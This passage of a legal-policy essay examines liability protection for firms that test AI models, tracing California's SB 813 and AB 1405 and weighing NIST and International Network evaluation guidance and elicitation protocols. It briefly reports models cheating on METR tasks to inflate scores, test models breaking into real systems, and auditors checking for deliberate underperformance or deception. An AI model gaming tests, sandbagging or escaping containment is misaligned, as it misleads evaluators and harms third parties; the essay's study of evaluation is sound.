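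A management framework goes out of date slowly because an instruction to review methods regularly stays useful when the methods change. That makes it easier to name in a law, but a court can learn less about a particular failure from an evaluator's compliance with it. Two evaluators that each have a committee, a risk register and an annual review might both qualify for a defense like Ohio's, even if only one of them gave the model working tools.

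A protocol is easier to check but goes out of date faster, so a sensible safe harbor would probably need some of each. It could require evaluators to do a minimum amount of testing, have a second team review surprising results, and look for new elicitation methods before each test. California has avoided much of this difficulty by choosing a weaker rule that treats compliance only as evidence.

### The firm that did the testing

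All these laws protect companies that build, use or secure a system, but not firms that test it. Texas's AI law applies mainly to people who develop or deploy AI systems, so an evaluator that only tests them has few duties under it and little use for its defense. The RISE Act would likewise give immunity to developers.

The difference matters most when the tested company escapes liability. Suppose an Ohio retailer hires a security firm to test its network, and thieves later steal customers' data through a weakness the firm missed. The retailer can defeat a tort claim by proving that it followed a framework, and can cite the test as part of its security program. The security firm probably can't use the same defense, because its alleged mistake was failing to find a weakness, not failing to implement security controls. The customers then have more reason to sue the security firm, if a court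 will accept that it owed them a duty.

The evaluators involved in the 2026 break-ins could face a clearer version of this problem. If a model under test had stolen customer data from an Ohio company, that company might have had a complete defense against its customers' tort claims, but the customers could still have sued the developer and the evaluator, whose own activity caused the breach.

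## California's law on independent AI verification

California, by contrast, has passed a law that covers the testers. The 2025 version of Senate Bill 813 would have given nearly complete protection from lawsuits over certified AI models. The version the governor signed on 9 September 2026 reduced that protection to a rule of evidence.

### A certificate in exchange for protection

In 2025, Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, proposed that private bodies authorised and supervised by the government should certify developers of advanced AI. Developers that chose to join would accept more scrutiny than the law required in return for protection from tort claims over their customers' misuse of a model.

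SB 813 offered a similar exchange with broader protection. The bill was about how long occupational therapists should keep patients' records until state senator Jerry McNerney replaced its text on 26 March 2025. Under the new version, reproduced in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB813 Latest Draft* (2025), the state's attorney general would designate private certifiers for three-year terms. Each certifier would write its own plan for judging whether developers took "heightened care" and followed best practices. The attorney general could choose among the applicants but could not change their plans.

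Anyone sued over a personal injury or property damage caused by an AI model would have had an affirmative defense if the model was certified when the injury happened. The defense would have failed only against claims of intentional misconduct, so a claimant who proved carelessness would still have lost.

The date of the injury could have decided a case. Suppose a certifier approved a model in June, and in September somebody published an elicitation technique that exposed a dangerous capability. A criminal used that capability to hurt one person in October, the certifier withdrew the certificate in November, and the criminal hurt another person in December. The developer would have had a complete defense against the October victim's lawsuit but none against the December victim's, although the same tests had missed the same capability. Until the certificate was withdrawn, the risk of lawsuits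 would also have given a developer that knew of the new technique no reason to try it.

Under the bill, the attorney general could revoke a certifier's designation if technology had made its methods obsolete, or if a model it had certified caused significant harm. But the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for the bill's first hearing, pointed out that the attorney general would have little information for this decision beyond the certifier's annual report and its audit of itself.

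Pillsbury, a law firm, called this a "certification shield" for AI developers, but the defense didn't mention developers and applied to any civil claim for injury or damage caused by a certified model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee therefore read it as protecting every defendant. In one of the committee's examples, a company put certified self-driving vehicles on public roads after noticing serious safety problems. If a vehicle killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer.

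On the same reading, the defense would have protected evaluators too. The bill called them "security vendors", meaning outside firms that a developer or certifier hires to look for risks. If an injured third party had sued one for missing a capability, the evaluator could have used the certificate as a defense. This was probably an accident of broad wording, since nothing in the committee's analysis suggests that anyone meant to protect evaluators. The defense covered only personal injury and property damage, so it wouldn't have helped an evaluator whose client sued over a worthless report.

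### From a defense to a presumption

The committee's analysis criticized the defense, arguing that a certified developer would have little economic reason to keep looking for new risks and that the likely result was a "check-the-box" approach to safety. Companies using the model would have a reason not to look for risks at all, since it is hard to show that a company caused harm intentionally if it didn't know about the risk.

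The committee also expected certifiers to compete for customers by lowering their standards. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, had told the committee that only a handful of bodies, including Fathom itself, were likely to qualify as certifiers. So few certifiers might not compete very hard at first, but the attorney general would have found it difficult to revoke a certifier's designation if that left developers with no other certifier to use.

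The Consumer Attorneys of California opposed the bill, arguing that courts didn't need a new rule because a company could already tell a jury that it had followed a good standard, and a court could already disregard a bad one. The law ended up close to that position 16 months later.

In May 2025 senators replaced the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had exercised reasonable care. The presumption protected only developers, so evaluators lost whatever protection the first version had given them. According to the bill texts collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a claimant could rebut the presumption by introducing "admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption".

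That looks much easier than what Texas law required of Sarah Milburn, whose experts had to address the regulator's reasoning about the seat belt. Evidence that a developer knew of a better elicitation technique and chose not to use it would probably have been enough, but the claimant would still have needed access to the files that showed this.

The bill then stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee. In its cost estimate, the committee warned that a presumption might encourage people to sue who otherwise wouldn't, and might make the cases more complex. It put court staff costs at about $10,500 per day. It is hard to see why a rule that favours defendants would attract claimants, though arguments about whether a certificate was valid would have taken up court time.

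McNerney revived the bill in January 2026 without the presumption. A state commission took over the attorney general's role, and the certifiers became independent verification organizations (IVOs). The Senate passed this version 31 to 7.

### Two standards instead of one

In June 2026 McNerney rewrote the bill again. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a seven-member commission that would publish two kinds of standard. A minimum compliance standard would set out what an AI system needs to meet state law's safety, reliability and security requirements. An advanced safety standard would identify systems that substantially exceed those requirements and reflect emerging best practices. IVOs would be the auditors qualified to apply the advanced standard. Outside experts could submit their own advanced standards, and the commission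 would have to review everything it publishes at least once a year.

A single published standard sets the minimum a company must do and gives it no credit for doing more. With a second, higher standard, a developer could prove that it had exceeded the minimum. But neither standard would have protected anyone from a lawsuit, so any reward for meeting the higher one would have had to come from customers, insurers or government buyers.

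Evaluators might have liked the second, advanced standard less. If an evaluator had tested a model only to the minimum standard and missed a problem, the claimant could have cited the advanced standard as proof that the state had recognised a better way of testing. That would have put some pressure on evaluators to improve, and more on those whose clients wouldn't pay for the advanced test.

The Assembly committee changed how often the commission must update its standards from "at least annually" to "regularly", so that the commission would not be constantly reviewing them as they multiplied. This is understandable for a small commission with many standards, but it removed the only deadline for updates. The same amendments included a rule about how courts should treat an audit, and the final law contains an altered version of that rule.

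The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to judge testing methods for medicine, finance, transport and everything else that uses AI. The Assembly Appropriations Committee expected ongoing costs, probably in the tens of millions of dollars, partly because the state would have to hire experts to turn other people's suggestions into standards. In August, legislators removed the commission and both tiers of standards from the bill, possibly in part because of the cost.

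### What the signed law does

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), regulates who may call themselves an IVO but contains little about how to test. Developers do not have to hire an IVO. California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria and application rules. An applicant must describe the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. Once designated, it must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report that summarises its methods.

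The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO for failing to follow appropriate standards, poor documentation, conduct that casts doubt on its competence, or "lapses in cybersecurity". Such lapses could include a test environment that lets a model reach real systems, so an IVO might lose its designation over an incident like the ones in 2026 even if nobody sued.

The June rewrite removed obsolete methods as a separate ground for revoking a designation. The agency could still treat badly outdated testing as a sign of incompetence, and it must regularly revise its criteria to reflect new technology and best practices.

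### Section 8898.4

Under the first provision on lawsuits in section 8898.4, the law does not "establish liability solely for failure to comply with a standard". The provision isn't limited to developers, so an evaluator that skipped a step could rely on it too. The evaluator would gain little, because although a claimant couldn't win merely by proving the omission, they could still sue for negligence and use it as evidence of carelessness.

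The second provision applies when a claimant alleges that a defendant's "development, modification, or use" of an AI system caused harm. The fact that someone performed an audit according to an identified standard is then "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer can tell the jury about the audit, and the claimant can reply that a better technique was available. The Restatement's rule for products that comply with safety regulations works similarly.

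This wording doesn't cover a claim against an evaluator for missing a capability. The claimant would allege that the evaluator carelessly described a dangerous model as harmless, not that the evaluator developed, modified or used the model in a way that caused the injury. Section 8898.4 therefore gives the evaluator no defense to such a claim. The evaluator could still offer its compliance as evidence of due care under ordinary negligence law.

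The provision could, however, apply to a claim against an evaluator whose test let a model break into a stranger's computers. The evaluator was using the model, and if it had trained the model further to draw out its abilities, it had also modified it. Compliance with the standard would be persuasive only if the standard covered containment.

It is also unclear which tests count as audits. The law defines only a "covered AI audit", which assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. In its letter supporting the bill, quoted in a Senate analysis on CalMatters, Anthropic distinguished these audits from the work of IVOs, which assess the models themselves. A two-week effort to get a model to hack a server plainly assesses the model. The July version referred to an audit "performed on the system or model", but the signed version omits those words.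 But the provision refers to "an audit" rather than a "covered AI audit", so a court could decide that it includes capability tests.

The definitions also leave it unclear who can become an IVO. An IVO must be an AI auditor, meaning someone who conducts a "covered audit", but the law never defines that term. If it means the same as "covered AI audit", an organisation that only tests models and never checks internal controls might not qualify. Yet under section 8898.4, an IVO can register without auditing compliance with state law. The agency will presumably read the definitions broadly, since excluding specialist evaluators would defeat the purpose that Anthropic and other supporters had in mind.

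It is also uncertain which standards will count. The July version of the rule covered audits that followed a standard the commission had published, while the signed law refers to a standard "identified" under the law. The agency must identify and consider existing standards when it decides who qualifies as an IVO, and it must convene working groups to help. But it has no duty to adopt a protocol for testing models, and the rule cannot apply to any audit until the agency identifies a standard. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, complained that the bill gave undefined standards weight in lawsuits.

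The Alliance also feared that courts would come to expect every developer to undergo voluntary audits. The law imposes no penalty for going without one, but a jury that hears about other companies' audits may well wonder why the developer being sued never had one. That could lead more developers to hire evaluators, though it would give them little reason to choose demanding ones.

### The same missed capability under each version

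In the first section's example, an evaluator followed the published standard but missed a dangerous ability, although its staff knew of a newer technique. Suppose the developer has whatever certificate or audit the relevant version of the legislation required, and someone the model later injures sues both companies for negligence.

| Version | Claim against the developer | Claim against the evaluator |
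|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Fails if the certificate was in force at the time of the injury | Fails too, on a literal reading |
| May 2025 | Starts with a presumption of reasonable care, which contrary evidence can overcome | No protection |
| January 2026 | No protection | No protection |
| June 2026 | Breaking a standard doesn't create liability by itself | Same as for the developer |
| Signed law | The jury weighs an audit done to an identified standard | Breaking a standard doesn't create liability by itself |

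Only the first version, which lasted about five weeks, gave the evaluator strong protection. The evaluator in this example followed the standard, so the later rule about breaking a standard doesn't help it.

The signed law could even make a claim against the evaluator more likely. A developer that wants credit for an audit must present it to the jury. The claimant's lawyers will then ask for the transcripts and the staff's messages, which may show that the evaluator knew about the newer technique. The lawyers would have had less reason to look if the developer had never mentioned the audit, and a complete defense might have ended the case before they saw these records.

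Official status might add to the risk. An injured Californian could argue that the state's designation of an IVO gave people confidence in the model, much as French courts reasoned about the European mark on PIP's implants. An American court might not accept this argument. The agency must also publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

Under the signed law, the developer still has a legal reason to try the newer technique, because a jury can blame the developer for relying on an old test. The March 2025 version would have removed that reason. The evaluator has the same reason in principle, but it is weaker because the evaluator is less likely to be sued.

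### Registration and records under AB 1405

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that amended SB 813, wrote a companion bill on AI auditors, AB 1405. The June version of SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 became law, but legislators removed that condition. California now has a registry of AI auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition.

The duties in AB 1405 had taken shape by the April 2025 version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyses in *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Auditors would have had to enrol with the state before doing any audit that state law required. Each would have submitted a description of its procedures detailed enough for an outsider to judge whether the auditor followed accepted best practices. The state would have published these descriptions and provided a way to report misconduct. No California law yet required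 an independent audit of an AI system, so at first no auditor would have had to enrol.

That version also banned auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report and from having any financial interest in a client other than the fee. An auditor could not take a job with a client within 12 months of auditing it, or audit a company that had employed it in the previous 12 months. The employment limits could exclude some of the best-qualified people in a field with so few specialists, but they would also make auditors less tempted to please a future employer.

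Auditors would have had to keep the documents supporting their results for at least ten years. If a missed capability surfaced late, a careful evaluator could use those records to show what it had tried, and a claimant could check them for omissions.

But the confidentiality rules would have made those records harder for the auditor to use. An auditor could disclose a client's confidential information to defend itself against a lawsuit by the client. In a lawsuit by an injured third party, it would have needed the client's written permission, a subpoena or some other legal authority to produce transcripts showing how thorough it had been. If the client was also a defendant and blamed the auditor, it might be reluctant to give permission. A better exception would cover any lawsuit about the audit and let the court keep sensitive material sealed.

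A more helpful exception let auditors share client information with other enrolled auditors for professional consultation, and with bodies that review the quality of their work. An evaluator puzzled by a low score could have asked an enrolled competitor whether the test set-up had caused it.

In its summary of this version of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists no liability protection for auditors. The committee also quoted a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations, which represent some of the companies likely to be audited. The letter argued that auditors should face "reputational and legal consequences for their misconduct, negligence, if not ethical violations". These groups opposed the bill and had an interest in making audits look unready, but a developer that pays for an audit has good reason to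 want a remedy if the auditor does it badly.

### Public goals and private tests

Fathom's approach belongs to a longer line of argument that includes "regulatory markets," a proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. A government would set the outcomes it wanted, license private regulators to achieve them, and require companies to hire one. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would check the outcomes rather than the methods.

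Supporters made a similar case for the June version of SB 813. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, wrote that the state would set goals such as safety and privacy while accredited experts checked whether AI systems met them. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued that technical requirements written into a statute could be obsolete before they took effect, and that a permanent commission could keep them current.

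The argument about obsolescence is good, but it supports the June bill better than the law that passed. The signed law has no commission and no standards of its own. The agency will judge applicants' methods when they apply and read a summary of those methods each year. This is a weak substitute for measuring whether the methods find dangerous abilities. Testing applicants on a model with a known hidden ability would be a stronger check.

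Critics of private testing worry that evaluators will compete on speed and price, because developers about to release a model want quick, cheap results. The Judiciary Committee warned of a race to the bottom among certifiers in its analysis of SB 813. But two months later, in its analysis of AB 1405, the committee argued that mandatory audits prevent a race to the bottom among developers, because every company must meet the same baseline and none can save money by skipping it.

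A compulsory audit stops developers from avoiding the test, but they can still look for a lenient evaluator if they choose who evaluates them and each evaluator sets its own standard. The March 2025 bill allowed both, and its complete defense made a lenient certificate very valuable. Under the signed law, developers still choose the evaluator and evaluators still propose their own methods, but a lenient audit helps a developer less because a jury can see how little the evaluator did. The law's weak protection may therefore improve the quality of testing more than the agency's supervision does.

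The technology trade group TechNet wanted California to rely instead on established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. These bodies can bring together far more experts than one state can, and their procedures make it harder for a single company to capture a standard. But the Chamber of Commerce, making a similar case, described a process in which thousands of experts work "over many years". That is probably too slow for a list of elicitation methods.

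### Payment by the tested company

The signed law lets an IVO accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses. The IVO may not agree to terms that make the payment, or its size, depend on the results. It must also reach its conclusions free of the company's control.

These rules prevent the most blatant conflict of interest, but evaluators still have a financial interest in being hired again. Suppose an evaluator charges $200,000 to test a model, whether or not it finds a dangerous ability. If the developer dislikes an alarming report and hires somebody else for its next four models, the evaluator loses $800,000 of future work. The evaluator can understand this without a contract term about the results. TÜV Rheinland's auditors also grew closer to the company that paid for their work.

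In a June 2026 policy framework quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, Anthropic recommended government funding or a common pool so that evaluators don't depend on any one company for money. It also recommended exploring a licensing system and letting evaluators publish their concerns as long as they protect confidential information. A pool would probably make evaluators more independent, although developers that paid into it might still try to influence who ran it.

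The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed in June 2026, would go further than California on licensing. It would have a federal centre license IVOs and require large developers to retain one twice a year. Under licensing alone, developers would still choose their evaluators. Some proposals would have the state assign evaluations to licensed verifiers instead, but they are not law in California.

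If the state assigned evaluators their work and fixed the terms, they would also have a stronger case for legal protection than any evaluator has today. An evaluator that negotiates its own contracts can turn down a client that offers too little time or access, charge more for a risky model, or insist on a cap on what the client can claim. Under state assignment, it would lose some of these options. Its case would be especially strong if the state had refused its request for more time.

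## When a published test lags behind better methods

California's new rule of evidence applies only to audits that follow an identified standard, and the state has not yet had to identify one. Several bodies have published guidance the state could consider, but most of it covers how evaluators should plan and record their elicitation and leaves them to decide how much to do.

### Guidance that evaluators could follow today

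The most obvious American candidate for a safe-harbor standard is NIST AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST published the first draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The guidelines are voluntary and cover tests that a computer can mark. Their intended readers include outside evaluators. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft's design principles include comparability, cost control and "performance optimization", NIST's term for elicitation. NIST intends to update the guidelines as the field advances but has not committed to a date.

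In August NIST published another draft, for organisations that want to design their own tests. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) describes it as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests". That flexibility may keep the framework useful for longer, but evaluators could hardly use it to prove that they had run the right test.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the fullest advice on elicitation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published it in July for outside evaluators, and it still cited NIST's first draft. It advises evaluators to decide what they want to learn and to try out prompts and settings on only some of the questions. As a starting point, it suggests exploring with two to five questions, tuning the set-up on 70–80% of the total and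 keeping 20–30% unseen for the final score. If an evaluator tried fifty prompts on the same questions and reported the best result, part of that result would be luck. Evaluators should also record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why.

Tasks used to tune the test set-up can't also be used for the final score. Suppose an evaluator has 100 hacking tasks, using 75 for tuning and 25 for the final score. If the model fails all 25, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that it would succeed on fewer than 12% of similar tasks with that set-up. If the evaluator skipped the tuning and the model failed all 100 tasks, that limit would fall to about 3%, but for a set-up that might be much worse. A larger collection of tasks would ease this trade-off, and the International Network accepts that the number of tasks matters more than the percentages used to split them.

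The Network's guidance sets no minimum budget or stopping point. It leaves open whether a cheaper version of a test counts as good practice, and what an evaluator with little money should do first. UK AISI lists how to set priorities in elicitation among the questions raised in the Network's discussions. It also summarises a partial answer from France's evaluation institute, which is that evaluators should first work out which results would matter to a decision.

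The guidance also excludes tests of agents, meaning models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, although much of the advice applies to them too. Hacking tests like Irregular's are usually agent tests, so an evaluator that wanted protection for this work would need a different protocol. The Network suggests several documents, including an example protocol from METR.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, published *Third-Party Assessments* in August 2025. The report presents members' practices as current and emerging "rather than prescribed standards", and adds that no such standards existed. An outside team can repeat the developer's tests or choose its own methods, and it needs an expert in the risk at issue, such as a security specialist for hacking. The Forum plans another report relating this work to established testing standards. An evaluator that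 cited the report in court could show that it had followed custom, but this would be a weak defense in such a small field.

Evaluators have also promised their own "new standard for independent evaluations" in Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, an invitation to the launch of a network of independent evaluators. The speakers included staff from METR, RAND and SecureBio, so other evaluators would probably take the standard seriously. The invitation contains no requirements on elicitation or revision.

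### Levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The paper's cost figures are their own very rough estimates.

| Level | Usual length | Access | Cost | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, from outside | $300,000–$600,000 | Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation |
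| AAL-2 | Months at least | Some internal access, logs and staff interviews | $1m or more | Problems in systems the auditor didn't sample |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to models and decisions | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Also hardware, with inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

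Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They do not think the two higher levels are feasible yet. A single small team could do an AAL-1 audit, while AAL-2 would require accredited organisations, perhaps with specialist subcontractors. At AAL-2 the auditor would also go beyond standard attacks and look for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming.

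An AAL-1 auditor looks for dangers that appear "under industry standard evaluation methods". The auditor could meet every requirement of that level and still miss a capability that only better elicitation would reveal, as the table indicates. Brundage and colleagues also recommend safe harbors for good-faith auditing if the auditor follows established best practices and the law avoids a "liability gap". If a legislature treated AAL-1 as best practice, a third party injured because of such a miss could recover damages only from the developer, if at all.

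The proposal is stricter about outdated methods than the security laws are. Auditors would state the assumptions behind their findings, and a finding would lapse automatically if an important assumption failed. A finding that assumed nobody had a better test set-up would lapse as soon as someone published one, whereas Ohio gives companies a year to adopt a new framework. Brundage and colleagues want continuous monitoring for such changes. They would also create an oversight body with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

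### The same model with a different method

Scores on tests of dangerous capabilities rise partly because models improve, so evaluators can measure the effect of the testing method only by trying different methods on the same model. Two recent comparisons on hacking tests suggest that the computing budget and the tools can both change the result.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites UK AISI's work on simulated attacks against computer networks. When AISI raised the computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the larger budget. If the 59% is a relative gain, a model that had completed ten steps of an attack would complete about sixteen. AISI's test therefore gave only a minimum for what the models could do.

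OpenAI also found that GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own hacking tests with compaction, which preserves important information from earlier steps as the record gets longer. So for some models, testing without compaction gives misleadingly low scores on long tasks. OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its products, and it is reporting AISI's result second-hand. But a developer that wanted evaluators to find less danger would have little reason to publicise methods that reveal more of it.

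An evaluator's budget can decide a test's result even when the rest of the set-up stays the same. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a simulated network on each independent attempt. An evaluator that makes ten attempts has a 60% chance of seeing no success, while a criminal who makes 100 has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt costs $20, a success costs $400 on average. OpenAI suggests that evaluators consider reporting this average cost, because a low success rate may still be dangerous when attempts are cheap.

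The Princeton University researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that the same agent often got different results on the same task under identical conditions. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could also make an agent fail. They ran each task five times and want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. In February, NIST published a statistical method that can estimate this sort of uncertainty more precisely, though only for the set-up the evaluator used.

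Methods for getting past a model's safeguards can also change its score, so evaluators should report whether the safeguards were on.

### When the scoring rule decides

Two evaluators can also run the same test and disagree about what counts as a success. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it. According to OpenAI, METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, but people who reviewed the runs found that some of the successes came from cheating. Leaving those successes out lowered the estimate to about six hours.

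Suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above ten hours. With the same runs, the developer would have had to add those safeguards under the first scoring rule but not under the second.

Excluding successes that came from cheating makes sense for most purposes, since a model that finds the answers in a stray file hasn't shown that it can do the work. It is less obviously right for a hacking test, because a model that breaks into the scoring software has shown some hacking ability even though it failed the assigned task. A protocol could require the evaluator to publish the score with and without these successes and describe the cheating, so that the developer can decide what it means for the risk at issue.

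### An evaluator who ran only the standard set-up

Suppose a protocol for hacking tests specifies 100 tasks, a standard set-up and a fixed budget. The developer has promised extra safeguards if its model completes 80 tasks. The model completes 60 with the standard set-up, and the evaluator reports that it is below the danger level. The model would have completed 95 with a context-management tool that the developer had already published for it. The evaluator knew about the tool but didn't try it. The developer releases the model without the safeguards, a criminal uses it with the tool to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the evaluator. Assume the court accepts that the evaluator owed the hospital a duty.

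If the protocol requires only the standard set-up, the evaluator has a complete compliance defense. If it incorporated the International Network's principles, the defense would be less clear, because the method has to suit the purpose. Evaluators can compare models by holding the prompts and settings constant, but to learn what one model can do, they need conditions that bring out its best performance. This evaluator used a method suited to comparison to draw a conclusion about the model's limits. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure" when the report includes a claim about capability.

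A state-of-the-art defense would probably fail because the tool was public, and a competent, well-funded team with the same access could have used it to repeat the 100 tasks. The defense would be stronger if the evaluator had tested the model a month before launch, when only the developer's staff had the tool. But OpenAI now gives evaluators specific guidance on getting the most out of its models. An evaluator that received such guidance couldn't easily claim ignorance, and a developer that withheld it would find it harder to blame the evaluator.

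The tool's existence alone might not count as a warning sign, since many tools make little difference to a particular model. The transcripts could contain one, for example if the model kept attacking machines it had already broken into or was still making progress when the budget ran out. A large gap between the evaluator's scores and the developer's could be another. The International Network advises evaluators to check a few early results against published scores and investigate large differences, mainly to catch a faulty copy of the model. If the developer had published a score of 95 on the same tasks, an evaluator who got 60 and stopped would have ignored that advice.

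Published results from other tests of the same model might also count as evidence. OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.5 does better on the company's hacking tests with compaction, so an evaluator that tests the model on long hacking tasks without compaction has reason to doubt a low score. A court might still want evidence from the same tasks.

A documented judgment would help only if it justified what the evaluator did. Suppose the evaluator wrote beforehand that it would use the standard set-up so that the developer could compare the model with last year's. That is a good reason to run the standard set-up, but it doesn't explain why the evaluator left out the tool or treated 60 as the model's limit. A note that the extra test needed two more weeks and the developer had refused to pay for them would help more, provided the evaluator disclosed this in the report.

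The report's wording therefore matters a great deal. One evaluator might write that the model is below the danger level. Another might write that the model completes at least 60 tasks, that the developer's tool has not been tried, and that the true figure could be above 80. The table compares their legal positions if both ran the same tests and the second had good reasons for stopping.

| Rule | "Below the danger level" | "At least 60, tool untried" |
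|---|---|---|
| Fixed-protocol defense | Protected | Protected |
| State-of-the-art defense | Probably not protected | Probably not protected |
| Protection until a warning sign | Depends on the records | Protected, because the report describes the doubt |
| Judgment rule | Probably not protected | Protected |

The second report is much more useful to the developer, but a fixed-protocol defense gives the evaluator no legal reason to write it. A legislature could easily fix this by limiting the defense to evaluators who list the important methods they didn't try. The state-of-the-art defense provides no legal reason to write the second report either. In an ordinary negligence case, though, the hospital would have trouble showing that such a frank report had misled the developer.

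### Why keep a fixed test at all

A fixed test makes results comparable, which is useful for safety. If one model completes 60 hacking tasks and its successor completes 80, a developer needs to know whether the successor is more dangerous or the second team was better at elicitation. METR therefore applies the same tasks, scoring method and small set of test set-ups to the models it reports together. When it expanded its tasks and moved to new testing software, it reported the change and retested models.

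A common method is also easier to check in court. A judge can verify that an evaluator ran 100 tasks with a specified budget, but may struggle to assess whether improvised methods were any good. If evaluators could choose any set-up, a developer could also look for an evaluator that tends to choose weak ones.

A shared set-up may not be fair to every model. OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models through Codex, its own coding agent, because users are likely to rely on it. It also gives the open-source version of Codex as an example of a shared set-up for comparing developers' systems. A competitor could reasonably object that its models work better with different tools. OpenAI accepts that a separate set-up for each task and model would be ideal for elicitation, but thinks this is impractical for now.

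A testing protocol can combine the two approaches. The evaluator would first run a baseline with fixed tasks, scoring, set-up and budget. It would then spend a required amount of time on open-ended testing, using methods it chooses and the strongest set-up the developer offers its users. It would report both results. Brundage and colleagues similarly want a standard process that lets auditors choose particular methods and change the scope when problems emerge. The developers in the Frontier Model Forum already use both repeated and open-ended tests, though they adjust the mix to the model and the risk.

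In the invented hacking case, the baseline score would still have been 60. But the open-ended part would have required the evaluator to test with the developer's tool, which would have revealed the score of 95 before release.

### How long the open part should last

A protocol could set a minimum number of weeks for open-ended testing, but it would also need a rule for stopping. The evaluator could, for example, keep doubling the token budget until the score levels off. Suppose the model in the hacking test completes 60 tasks with 10 million tokens per task, 70 with 20 million, 76 with 40 million and 77 with 80 million. The last doubling added only one task, so the evaluator could stop raising the budget and try another method. By then it would have used up to 150 million tokens per task, or 15 times the baseline.

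This rule has two weaknesses. With 100 tasks, chance alone could easily move the score by four points, so the evaluator would have to repeat the larger runs before concluding that progress had stopped. Also, a flat score shows only that more budget no longer helps this set-up, and the developer's tool might still raise the score from 77 to 95.

An evaluator may run out of money before the score levels off. AISI's results were still improving at 100 million tokens, and nobody can keep doubling the budget indefinitely. An evaluator that has to stop early should report its best score as a lower bound, along with the budget and the size of the last improvement. A safe harbor could protect an evaluator that clearly disclosed it had stopped for lack of money, but not one that presented the same score as the model's maximum.

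Evaluators could save some money by following the French institute's advice. If a model completes five tasks in the baseline and the developer's threshold is 80, a modest search for better methods may be enough. A model that completes 60 should get a much longer search, because a single improvement could take it over the threshold. The protocol could tie the minimum length of open-ended testing to the gap between the baseline score and the threshold. But the evaluator would then have an incentive to keep the baseline score low, so someone else would have to check it, perhaps by rerunning a sample of the tasks.

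The combined protocol might also reduce the caution that Kang and colleagues found among auditors, who preferred familiar procedures when they expected to defend their judgment. An evaluator wouldn't have to justify departing from the standard method, because the protocol would require some departure. It might still pick the most conventional methods that qualified. A court could count the weeks of open-ended testing far more easily than it could judge the quality of that testing.

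### Using open tests to revise the baseline

Open-ended testing would also give a standards body the evidence it needs to revise the standard, because each evaluation would compare the fixed method with newer ones on the same model. If a new method repeatedly found, say, ten more tasks in every 100 than the fixed method, the body could add it to the next version without waiting for an annual review. Evaluators would have to share their results, but some would rather keep a successful method secret for commercial or security reasons. They could tell the body how large the gap was and describe the method in confidence.

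NIST's record suggests that even a well-staffed agency needs time to revise testing standards. It allowed 60 days for comments on its January draft, and in July the International Network was still working from that version. NIST is also preparing a broader standard for AI testing through several drafts, with comments on an outline due by September 2025. A measured gap between the published test and a better method could justify a faster procedure for adding that method, while the rest of the protocol followed the usual timetable.

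After each change to the baseline, new scores could not be compared with earlier ones unless someone retested older models under the new version. Developers may have withdrawn those models by then. If a protocol is meant to produce comparable results, developers would therefore need to keep at least a few old models available to evaluators, and someone would need to pay for the retests.
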